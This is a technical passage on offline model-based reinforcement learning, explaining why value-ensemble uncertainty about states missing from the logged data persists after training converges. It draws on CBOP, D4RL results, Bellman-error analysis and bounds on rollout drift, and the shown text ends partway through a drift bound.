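# Whether value uncertainty from unfamiliar states persists after offline reinforcement learning has converged

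## Offline reinforcement learning, learned models and value ensembles

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions in sequence. A program called the agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't act while it learns, and learns only from a fixed record of what some other controller did. The approach appeals to people working on driving, robotics or medicine, where trial and error is too expensive or dangerous.

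Many offline methods first train a simulator on the dataset, then use both to train the agent. In the simulator, the agent soon reaches states that are not in the dataset, and the method has to estimate their value. Early in training, these estimates are guesses. It matters whether they are still guesses after training has converged, because a policy that maximises them will steer towards the state with the highest estimate even if that estimate is wrong.

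### The Bellman update

A state $s$ describes the environment at one moment; for a simulated walking robot, it lists the positions and speeds of the joints. An action $a$ is what the agent does in that state, such as applying a set of motor torques. The environment then returns a number, the reward $r$, and a next state $s'$. These four items make up one transition. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions from states, and the aim is to find a policy that collects the largest total reward over time. Later rewards count for less because each step into the future multiplies a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

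The value function $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. The agent has to estimate it. The usual method rests on a simple identity: the value of a step equals the reward for that step plus the discounted value of wherever the step leads. As a training rule this becomes the Bellman update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

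The right-hand side is the target. In practice $Q$ is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to shrink the squared gap between $Q(s,a)$ and the target, averaged over many transitions. The target contains a value estimate, so training pulls one estimate towards another, which is called bootstrapping.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, label the two estimates in the formula to distinguish their roles. The update changes the value at $(s,a)$, a pair from the data. It uses, but does not directly change, the value at $(s', \pi(s'))$, where the action comes from the policy being trained. If that second pair also occurs in the data as a starting pair, another update will correct its value. If it does not, training never compares its value with any reward. The estimate may still drift, because one set of weights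 serves all inputs, but no update corrects it directly.

### Learning from a fixed log

Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of recorded transitions, called the logged data. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced this data. The policy being trained, called the learned policy, may prefer actions that the behaviour policy rarely or never took. The training target is then computed from value estimates for those actions, which the data has not corrected.

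Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) showed how much damage this does in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trained two agents with the same algorithm on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Both agents learned from the same stored transitions, but only one controlled the robot. The agent that never acted did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable.

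Errors in both directions might be expected to cancel out. They do not, because the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose that five actions are all truly worth 10 and that their estimates come out at 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13. The average is correct, yet the policy chooses the action estimated at 13, and 13 goes into the target. The excess of 3, slightly discounted, then becomes part of the value of the preceding state and travels back from there. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put the accumulation into a formula. Write $\zeta_k$ for the total error of the estimate after $k$ rounds of updates and $\delta_k$ for the error that round $k$ adds by missing its own target. Then

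$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

Training reduces $\delta_k$ only at the state-action pairs in the log. When Kumar and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on expert recordings of the halfcheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the policy earned negative returns while its estimated values were positive and extremely large. Adding more expert recordings did not fix the problem.

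If an agent that can act in its environment overrates an action, it will try that action, get a worse result than it predicted, and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that this correction never happens offline. They also worked out the simplest case exactly, where a table holds a separate value for every state and action. In that case Q-learning, the version of the update in which the policy always takes the highest-valued action, converges to the solution of an altered problem. In this problem, any state-action pair missing from the log leads straight to an end state and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table.

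### Two uses of a learned model

One way to handle missing data is to generate it with a learned model, the simulator mentioned above. This is a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. Researchers usually train an ensemble of these networks on the logged data. In *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, which introduced the method CBOP, Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained 30 networks, each with its own starting weights and sequence of data batches, and kept the 20 that best predicted held-out transitions.

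A rollout is produced by running the learned policy inside the model. Starting from a logged state, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and the process repeats. Some methods draw an ensemble member at random for each step. CBOP uses one member for the whole rollout, so 20 members produce 20 rollouts that start from the same state and gradually separate. Small prediction errors feed into later predictions, which makes long rollouts inaccurate. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) therefore kept rollouts short in *When to Trust Your Model* and branched each one from a real state. They designed this procedure for agents that also act in the environment, but it became the usual starting point for offline work.

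A method can train on the rollouts by storing the generated transitions as additional data, so the Bellman update also changes values at rollout states. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says generated transitions are roughly 5 to 20 times as numerous as real ones once the model is somewhat trusted.

Value expansion uses the rollout only to compute a better target for a logged state. Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it. In the notation of Jeong and colleagues, the $h$-step target for a logged transition is

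$$\hat R_h(s,a,s') = \sum_{t=0}^{h} \gamma^t\, \hat r_t + \gamma^{h+1}\, Q(\hat s_{h+1}, \hat a_{h+1})$$

The first reward and the first next state come from the log, and hats mark the model's predictions for later steps. With $h=0$ the formula is the ordinary Bellman target. With $h=2$ it adds two predicted rewards and evaluates the value function at the third state after the start. As the rollout gets longer, the target depends more on the model and less on the value function, but only gradually. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $h=10$, the longest horizon in CBOP, the terminal value still has a weight of about 0.9.

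So the accuracy of $Q$ at rollout states matters a great deal. Feinberg and colleagues calculated that with a near-perfect model, an $H$-step rollout shrinks the mean squared error of the value estimate by a factor of $\gamma^{2H}$, provided that the value function is as accurate at rollout states as at the states it trains on. They found that this condition rarely holds, and that training the value function on rollout states as well improved performance greatly. CBOP updates values only at logged states and actions. From here on, "value expansion" without qualification means the version that doesn't train on rollout states.

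| Use of the model | Where training changes the value | Where the target reads a value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Logged states and actions | Logged next states, with the learned policy's actions |
| Value expansion | Logged states and actions | The rollout state at the chosen horizon |
| Training on rollouts | Logged states and actions, and rollout states before the last | The next state of every transition, including the last state of each rollout |

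In value expansion, a state that appears only in rollouts influences training but never receives an update itself. Most such states do receive updates when the value function is trained on the rollouts. The exceptions are edge-of-reach states, which fixed-length rollouts can reach only at their last step under any policy.

### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. If a robot's foot sometimes slips on a given surface, no amount of data will make it possible to know whether it will slip next time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model ensemble separates the two. Each member predicts a bell curve over next states. The width of the individual curves captures the environment's randomness, while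 the distance between the members' predictions, called model disagreement, reflects lack of data and would vanish with infinite data.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) further divides epistemic uncertainty into two parts. One part exists because the log covers only some states and actions. The other exists because a finite log is compatible with more than one model of the environment, even for the states and actions it covers.

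The same device works for values. A value ensemble consists of $M$ value functions, all trained for the same policy but from different starting weights, and value disagreement is the spread of their predictions at one state and action:

$$\sigma_Q^2(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(Q_m(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

where $\bar Q$ is their mean. The idea is that logged rewards pull all members towards similar answers where data are plentiful, and that elsewhere each member extrapolates in its own way. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reading, in which the members are samples from a distribution over plausible value functions, close together where data are rich and far apart where they are scarce.

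*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (Buckman, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) uses ensembles of models and value functions to compute targets at several horizons, then weights each horizon in inverse proportion to its target's variance. CBOP weights the horizons in the same way, then subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the result. This lower confidence bound, $\mu - \psi\sigma$, makes the target conservative only where the ensembles disagree.

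Disagreement is only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, though, and the two can differ. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, checked a released model ensemble for a four-legged robot against recorded motion. Across a hundred steps, the disagreement ranked the prediction errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but badly understated their size. Only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected from a calibrated normal distribution. Some of the shortfall came from the code, which fed every member the ensemble's average prediction at each step. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%. The test covered one robot, one gait and one dataset, and it concerned predicted states, not values. Even so, it is reason enough not to assume that the answer is known whenever the ensemble agrees.

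### The D4RL tasks

Much of the evidence comes from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for offline learning. Its most common tasks use three simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward: the hopper, the halfcheetah, and walker2d, a two-legged walker. Each robot has several logs, which differ in the skill of the behaviour policy.

The random log comes from an untrained policy. For the medium log, Fu and colleagues trained a policy online, stopped it early, and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. The medium-replay log holds all the data collected while training the policy to that level. In the original release it was much smaller, with about 200,000 steps for the hopper and 100,000 for each of the others. The medium-expert log mixes expert and weaker data in equal amounts, for a total of two million steps. Jeong and colleagues also used expert logs,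 which record a fully trained policy, and full-replay logs, which cover the whole course of training from random behaviour to expert.

The type of log determines which states are unfamiliar. A randomly controlled hopper soon falls over, so its log has little of the steady hopping that fills an expert log. A full-replay log has some falls and some steady hopping.

To compare results across robots, Fu and colleagues rescale a policy's average return:

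$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

A score of 0 represents uniformly random actions and 100 represents an expert agent trained online, though a good offline policy can score above 100. CBOP's hopper policies, for example, scored 31.4 when trained on the random log, 102.6 on the medium log and 111.4 on the expert log. The score measures the policy's return in the true simulator, so a high score does not establish that the value estimates used to train it were accurate or that their uncertainty was small.

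In an appendix to the CBOP paper, Jeong and colleagues split the variance of an $h$-step target into a part from the value ensemble and a part from the model ensemble. The model ensemble is fixed before policy training starts, while the value functions keep changing until training ends. They ask whether the value part "would vanish and become unnecessary when the policy and value function have converged".

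## What it means for training to converge, and what stays unknown

Practitioners usually say that training has converged when the loss and the policy's return level off. A stricter sense requires the value function to solve the learned model's Bellman equation, so that another Bellman update using the model's predictions would not change the estimate for any state or action. The strictest sense is accuracy, where the estimate equals the return that the policy would collect in the real environment. Accuracy would leave no uncertainty about the values, but neither flat training curves nor an exact solution of the learned model's equation guarantees it.

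### Flat curves and small Bellman errors

Flat training curves don't guarantee that the value function satisfies the model's Bellman equation. Value expansion updates values only at logged states, so the loss can level off while the values at rollout states are still far from satisfying the equation.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied how well solving the Bellman equation predicts accuracy. They kept the policy fixed and compared two errors. The Bellman error $\epsilon$ is the gap between the two sides of the equation, and the value error $\Delta$ is the gap between the estimate and the policy's true value. The two are related by

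$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

Value errors of the same sign largely cancel in this formula. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value function that is too high by 100 everywhere has a Bellman error of only 1. Still, if the Bellman error is exactly zero at every state and action, the value error is zero too.

That guarantee disappears when the log is incomplete. Suppose a log holds a single transition, from $s_0$ to $s_1$, and every reward in the environment is zero, so all true values are zero. If the estimates are $C$ at $s_0$ and $C/\gamma$ at $s_1$, for any number $C$, the Bellman error on the log is zero but the value error at $s_0$ is $C$. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that if the policy can reach a state-action pair missing from the log, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the log.

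Their experiments also showed that a small Bellman error on logged data is poor evidence of an accurate value function. They took expert policies for simulated robots, collected logs from those policies and noisier versions of them, and trained value functions by minimising the Bellman error directly. On the halfcheetah, training on the expert's log gave a mean squared Bellman error of 0.96 and a value error of 3% of the average true value. With the noisiest log, the Bellman error fell to 0.09, but the value error rose to 50%. On that same log, fitted Q-evaluation, which holds the target fixed while it updates the estimate, finished with a much larger Bellman error of 144 but a smaller value error of 25%.

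A learned model makes predictions for the missing state-action pairs, so its Bellman equation again has a single solution. That solution is the policy's value in the model, which may differ from its value in the real environment.

### Value in the model and value in the environment

Once the model and the policy are fixed, each state-action pair has exactly one learned-model value, which is the return the policy would collect if the model were the environment. Jeong and colleagues, whose method CBOP estimates this value, note that computing it directly would take an endless rollout. An algorithm's estimate may therefore be far off early in training. More computation can resolve this uncertainty about the value without any new facts, just as it can for the millionth digit of pi.

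Computation can teach a learner a great deal in this way. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play at board games from the rules alone. In classical information theory, deterministic processing creates no information, so AlphaZero would seem to have learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues argue that the theory assumes a learner with unlimited computing power, and they propose a measure of what a limited learner can extract. An agent practising inside a learned model is also a limited learner, and it can discover consequences of the model that were far from obvious at the start.

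But AlphaZero had the true rules, whereas an offline agent has a model fitted to a log. The policy's value in the real environment may depend on facts missing from the log, which only new data can supply.

A small example shows the difference between the two quantities. The log contains a state S but not a state U, and the learned policy's action in S leads to U. That step gives no reward, and the episode ends at U with a reward. Two models fit the log equally well, but model A predicts a reward of 0 at U and model B predicts 10. There is no reason to prefer either model, so each has a probability of one half. The discount factor is 0.9.

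| | Value of U | Value of S |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, solved exactly | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, solved exactly | 10 | 9 |
| Mean | 5 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 4.5 |

Training has converged in both models, so another update would change nothing. The standard deviation of 4.5 at S remains because it comes from not knowing which model is right. If a single value function were instead trained on equal numbers of transitions from both models, it would converge to 4.5 for S. The real value is either 0 or 9, so that estimate would be wrong by 4.5 in either case.

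One visit to U in the real environment reduces the standard deviation to zero. If the reward there is 10, for example, S is worth 9. If the reward at U were itself random, it would take several visits. The standard deviation of 4.5 also depends on models A and B being equally likely. If earlier knowledge made A nine times as likely as B, it would be 2.7, and further training would change neither figure.

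### Data that cannot reduce the uncertainty

A longer log would not necessarily remove epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined as the part that more data would remove, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a construction much like S and U to show that this definition fails.

The construction has two regions, input 0 and input 1, and a hidden fair coin flip $J$. At input 0, every label is a fresh coin flip unrelated to $J$. At input 1, the label equals $J$. All the training data come from input 0, and the task is to predict the label at input 1.

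Young uses the field's standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information between $J$ and the label to be predicted, given the data. This is how much knowing $J$ would reduce uncertainty about the label. Here it equals $\log 2$, or one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. It stays at $\log 2$ however many examples the dataset has, because labels at input 0 contain no information about $J$. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric, since anyone who knew $J$ would predict the label perfectly. A single label from input 1 would reduce it to zero.

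Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on what data someone can collect. Young formalises this with acquisition classes, which are sets of permitted ways to gather more observations. For each class, the irreducible part is the lowest epistemic uncertainty that any permitted plan can reach, with any budget. The usual two kinds of uncertainty then become three:

| Kind | What removes it | In offline reinforcement learning |
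|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing | Randomness in the environment |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | A longer log from the same behaviour policy |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | A log from a policy that visits the missing states |

The uncertainty about U is mechanism-reducible. Lin, Wang and Zheng made a similar distinction between gaps in a log's coverage and its limited size.

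Young also proves that no classification can satisfy both the standard measure and the standard definition. In the construction, the measure counts all the uncertainty as epistemic, while the definition excludes it because more training data never removes it. Young argues that the literal definition is built into working systems, such as those that respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source. This answers the objection that "reducible" only means reducible by some data or other. Calibration checks don't expose the problem. A predictor that gives each label at input 1 a probability of one half is perfectly calibrated across many such problems, even though it has no information about $J$.

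Adding noise to the same construction shows how fast the epistemic uncertainty falls. Let the label at input 1 match $J$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$. With data from input 0 only, the uncertainty stays at $c = \log 2 - h(\varepsilon)$, where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 0.368 nats (using natural logarithms). Observations from input 1 reduce the uncertainty geometrically, to at most $\rho^k$ after $k$ observations, where $\rho = 2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\rho$ is 0.6, so ten observations reduce the uncertainty to at most about 0.006 nats.

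Real logs may overlap slightly with the states in question. If a fraction $\eta$ of the training inputs come from input 1, the uncertainty after $n$ examples satisfies

$$\frac{c}{2}\left(1-\eta(1-2\varepsilon)^2\right)^n \;\le\; \mathrm{EU}_\eta(n) \;\le\; \left(1-\eta(1-\rho)\right)^n$$

Any positive overlap eventually brings the uncertainty to zero, but the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\eta$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and a million examples, the number of steps in a D4RL medium log, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains on average if one example in two million comes from input 1. If twelve in a million do, less than 0.01 nats remains. The remaining uncertainty depends much more on the expected number of visits to input 1 than on the length of the log.

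More data from the covered region can even increase the uncertainty. Young shows that, on average, an observation $Z$ reduces the epistemic uncertainty about a target $Y_\star$ by

$$I(J;Z \mid D) - I(J;Z \mid Y_\star, D)$$

where $D$ is the existing data. The first term is what $Z$ reveals about $J$. The second is what $Z$ would reveal about $J$ to someone who already knew the target. When observations from the covered region cannot reveal $J$ by themselves, the first term is zero. The second is never negative, so the uncertainty cannot fall. In an experiment with two families of smooth random curves that behave identically over the training range and differ only beyond it, the uncertainty rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32. The increase is small, but it occurred at every step.

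These theorems are about predicting a label and do not involve policies or discounted rewards. They apply to the example because the reward at U is such a label, and the Bellman equation carries any uncertainty about that reward back to the value of S.

### Why rollouts add no information about the environment

A learned model can generate transitions from U in any quantity, which looks like the missing data. But the model was itself computed from the log. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply a general theorem, the data processing inequality, to this kind of loop. Let $X$ be the source that a learner wants to know about, $D$ the data drawn from it, and $Z$ anything computed from $D$, possibly with the help of random numbers unrelated to $X$. Then

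$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

In offline reinforcement learning, $X$ is the environment and $D$ is the log. The learned model, its rollouts, the value function and the policy are all examples of $Z$. If someone runs each model a million times, model B will produce a reward of 10 at U every time, and model A will produce 0 every time. We can tell from these results which model is running, but not which one is right.

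*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) reaches the same bound for generators trained on recordings of a physical system, and compares sampling from them to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no resolution. Synthetic samples can still improve an estimate, but only through the bias the generator introduces by smoothing the real data, much as a regulariser does. Rollouts can therefore improve a policy's performance in the real environment by smoothing the logged data and computing its consequences, but they add no evidence about U.

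Li and colleagues identify one way for language models that train on their own outputs to escape the limit. The training loop can gain information if it includes a signal with information about $X$ that is not in $D$, such as a proof checker. An offline agent has such a signal if an engineer writes a known reward function into the simulator, or a rule that ends the episode when the robot falls. A correct rule that covers U determines the reward there before the first rollout.

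### The variance of values across plausible environments

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, give the uncertainty about real values an exact definition. They start from a posterior $\Phi$, a probability distribution over environments given the data. In each possible environment $p$, the policy $\pi$ has a definite value $V^{\pi,p}(s)$. The epistemic uncertainty at $s$ is the variance of that value across environments:

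$$\mathbb{V}(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{p\sim\Phi}\left[V^{\pi,p}(s)\right]$$

One way to estimate this uncertainty is to sample environments from the posterior, solve the Bellman equation in each, and take the variance of the solutions. The table for S and U shows this method with two environments.

Luis and colleagues prove that the variance also obeys a Bellman equation of its own. Write $\bar p$ for the average transition probabilities under the posterior and $\bar V$ for the average value. Then

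$$\mathbb{V}(s) = \gamma^2\left(\ell(s) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,s'\sim\bar p}\left[\mathbb{V}(s')\right]\right)$$

$$\ell(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,\bar p}\left[\bar V(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\Phi}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,p}\left[V^{\pi,p}(s')\right]\right]$$

The local term $\ell(s)$ is the total variance in the value of the next state minus the average variance from randomness in the policy and the environment. The expectation in the first equation carries uncertainty back from later states, just as the ordinary Bellman update carries back value. The discount factor is squared because variance is in squared units.

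The result also extends to unknown rewards, so it covers the example. The reward at U is 0 or 10 with equal probability, so the variance there is 25. The step from S to U is certain, so it adds no local uncertainty. The variance at S is therefore $0.81 \times 25 = 20.25$, and the standard deviation is 4.5, as before. An algorithm that iterates this recursion will converge to 20.25. The variance would be zero only if the posterior left no doubt about the policy's value, and the posterior changes only when the data change.

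The theorem requires that transition probabilities from different states be independent under the posterior, and that no state recur within an episode. A table of separate transition probabilities meets the first condition, but a neural network doesn't, because its shared weights link the states. Adding the time step to each state's description meets the second condition when episodes have a fixed length. In a small example, Luis and colleagues obtained a variance of 15.7 at the starting state. An earlier recursion, which gives only an upper bound, returned 21.3 because it counted some of the environment's randomness as ignorance.

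*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, applies the recursion offline. It uses a single algorithm that favors uncertain values when it can explore and avoids them when it has only logged data. The disagreement of a trained value ensemble is at best an estimate of the posterior variance, and Young has separate theorems on when that estimate fails.

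### How much of the shortfall more training can remove

Uncertainty about values matters because it costs reward. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split that cost into parts. They take the shortfall of a learned policy $\hat\pi$, meaning the return of the best policy $\pi^*$ minus the return of $\hat\pi$. At each state and action, they define an error $\iota$ as the result of a Bellman update in the true environment minus the current estimate $\hat Q$. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, restate the split for discounted rewards:

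$$\text{shortfall} = \underbrace{-\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_t]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_t]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\langle \hat Q_t,\, \pi^*_t - \hat\pi_t\rangle\right]}_{\text{optimisation error}}$$

Spurious correlation arises because the learned policy depends on the same data as the errors, so it leads to states whose estimated values happen to be too high. Intrinsic uncertainty is the error along the path of the best policy. Optimisation error is the difference in estimated value between the best policy's actions and the learned policy's actions, and it is zero or negative once the learned policy always picks the action with the highest estimated value.

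If the agent in the example also has a second action at S, well covered by the log and known to be worth 6, it can make either of two mistakes, depending on which model it relies on.

| | Trusts B, but U really pays 0 | Trusts A, but U really pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy's choice at S | Go to U | Take the logged action |
| Best choice at S | Take the logged action | Go to U |
| Spurious correlation | 9 | 0 |
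| Intrinsic uncertainty | 0 | 9 |
| Optimisation error | −3 | −6 |
| Shortfall | 6 | 3 |

In both columns the agent has solved its model exactly and chosen the best action according to its estimates, so further training would not change the shortfall. A penalty on uncertain values would help in the first column by steering the agent to the logged action, but not in the second, where the agent already avoids U and loses 3 by doing so. Jin and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty removes the harm from spurious correlation, but that no algorithm can eliminate the intrinsic uncertainty in general. Deng and colleagues write that the error from limited data "persists throughout the learning process".

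### Whether generalisation can settle the value of U

The example assumes that two models fit the log equally well, but a real network that has seen many states resembling U may generalise and predict U's reward correctly even if the log contains no visit to U. Policy-evaluation experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues give this some support. Their logs contained none of the exact actions the evaluated policy would choose, yet with the least noisy logs, fitted Q-evaluation had a value error of only 3% on the hopper and on a simulated humanoid. They attribute this success to generalisation, which has to work during training because the training targets depend on it.

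Jin and colleagues work out what generalisation requires in a case simple enough to solve. Suppose that rewards and transitions are linear functions of a known feature vector $\phi(s,a)$. A valid bound on the error of an estimated Bellman update is then

$$\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi(s,a)}$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant and $\Lambda$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the logged pairs. If 99 logged pairs have the same unit-length feature vector as U, the square root is 0.1, even though U itself never occurs in the log. If the features of U are at right angles to every logged feature vector, the square root is 1, and no amount of further logging of the same kind will lower it. In the first case, the log does settle U to a good approximation, provided that the environment really is linear in those features.

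Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, study how much can be known about a policy's value without trusting a fitted model to extrapolate. For one-step decisions, they split this value into a part from actions the log covers and a part from actions it doesn't. The data identify only the first part. Khan and colleagues bound the second by assuming that outcomes change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between cases. To apply this to U, suppose that the nearest logged state has a known value of 8 and lies at distance 2. If $L = 1$, the value of U is between 6 and 10, which rules out model A. If $L = 5$, it is between −2 and 18, which is consistent with both models.

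The choice of $L$ comes from knowledge of the problem, and we cannot use the log to check that it holds at U. The same is true of the linear features and of the similarity between states that a neural network relies on to extrapolate. A correct assumption of this kind does reduce the uncertainty, because it adds information that the log lacks, and it helps most when U is near the data. Fujimoto and colleagues collected their logs with noisy copies of the policy they were evaluating, so their low errors are weaker evidence about states far from any in the log.

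## Why rollouts keep reaching states the logged data lacks

Uncertainty about the value of a state like U affects training only if rollouts reach it. Jeong and colleagues argue that some rollouts will "inevitably visit unseen states", even after convergence, because a log covers only part of the state space. They add that such visits become more likely as the learned policy moves away from the behaviour policy. Some rollouts can easily leave the data, but whether a change of policy makes this happen more often depends on which states the new policy visits.

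### How a rollout leaves the data

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) explains that in model-based training, the real data determine where the model is accurate and supply the states from which rollouts start. A rollout therefore begins where the model is most reliable. It can then leave the data because the log has gaps, the model makes errors, or the learned policy picks actions that the log lacks.

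How well a log covers the states a policy needs depends on how the data was collected as well as on the log's size. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) introduced *MOReL*, an offline method that penalises policies for entering unfamiliar states. For each of four simulated robots, they trained it on two logs of equal size, one from a partly trained policy and one from a policy acting at random. The hopper's final return was 3,642 with the partly trained policy's log and 2,354 with the random log. For the halfcheetah, the returns were 6,028 and 2,698. Fewer of the transitions in the random logs came from the states that a good policy needs.

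To show how model errors compound, Janner and colleagues replayed one sequence of 450 hopper actions 1,000 times in their learned model. The predictions spread further apart with every step, until the regular hopping motion was hard to recognise. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how error grows in models of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, using about six million simulated transitions. A model trained on 32-step forecasts had an error of 0.31 standard deviations over 32 steps and 0.43 over 160. A model trained mostly on 8-step forecasts had a lower error over 32 steps (0.27) but a higher one over 160 (0.46). The model with the lowest error over 160 steps was trained on forecasts that stopped once its ensemble's predictions differed too much, and its error still grew from 0.29 over 32 steps to 0.39 over 160.

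Because of these errors, even the behaviour policy can reach states outside the logged data when it is run in a learned model, although some errors may instead pull a rollout back towards familiar states. A perfect model does not keep rollouts within the logged data either. When Sims and colleagues used the true dynamics and cut rollouts from 30 steps to 10, value estimates exploded.

The learned policy can also depart from the log by choosing an action in a familiar state that the log never paired with that state, as it does when it goes from S to U. In CBOP, the policy starts close to the log because Jeong and colleagues first train it to imitate the logged actions. They then improve it for 1,000 epochs, and each improvement can move it further from the log.

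### Why longer training does not stop it

The log and the model are both fixed once policy training begins, so the gaps in the log and the errors in the model don't change during training. Only the policy changes. It is trained to increase estimated return, and nothing in that objective keeps it near the data. Once the policy converges, its difference from the behaviour policy also stays constant, so new rollouts reach states outside the data at the same average rate, however many the algorithm generates.

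Janner and colleagues' MBPO can fill gaps in its data because its agent keeps acting in the real environment. If the policy moves to new states, the next batch of real data comes from those states, and the algorithm refits the model to it. An offline agent can only generate more rollouts from the same model.

### The chance of leaving within a given number of steps

Suppose that at each step a rollout has a probability $p$ of leaving the data, whatever the cause. It stays inside for $h$ steps with probability $(1-p)^h$, so the chance that it leaves at some point is

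$$1-(1-p)^h$$

| Steps in the rollout | $p = 0.005$ | $p = 0.02$ | $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| 30 | 14% | 45% | 79% |
| 100 | 39% | 87% | 99% |

CBOP starts 20 ten-step rollouts from each logged state. If the probability $p$ of leaving the data at each step is 0.02, an average of 3.7 of these rollouts would leave it. If $p$ is 0.05, the average would be 8.

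These values of $p$ are illustrative. In a real rollout $p$ varies, because a rollout near the edge of the data is more likely to leave it than one in the middle. If $p$ starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point per step, 43% of rollouts leave within ten steps, compared with 10% if it stays at 1%. The formula also counts rollouts that leave and come back, so it overstates how many are outside the data at the final step.

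The word "inevitably" is accurate as long as $p$ is above zero and there are many rollouts. Even if $p$ is one in 100,000, about 100 of every million ten-step rollouts will leave the logged data. None will leave if $p$ is exactly zero, which can happen when the log covers everything the policy does and the model is accurate there.

### A bound on how far rollouts drift

Janner and colleagues derive an upper bound on the drift, with separate terms for the model's errors and the change of policy. They compare the behaviour policy acting in the real environment with the learned policy acting in the learned model, starting both from the same distribution of states. They measure the distance between the resulting distributions by total variation, the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1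 for distributions with no overlap.

Let $\epsilon_m$ be an upper limit on the average distance between the real and predicted next-state distributions, at the states and actions of the behaviour policy. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest distance between the two policies' action probabilities at any state. If $d_t$ is the distribution of states after $t$ steps of the real process and $\hat d_t$ is the distribution after $t$ steps of the rollout, then

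$$D_{TV}(d_t, \hat d_t) \le t\,(\epsilon_m + \epsilon_\pi)$$

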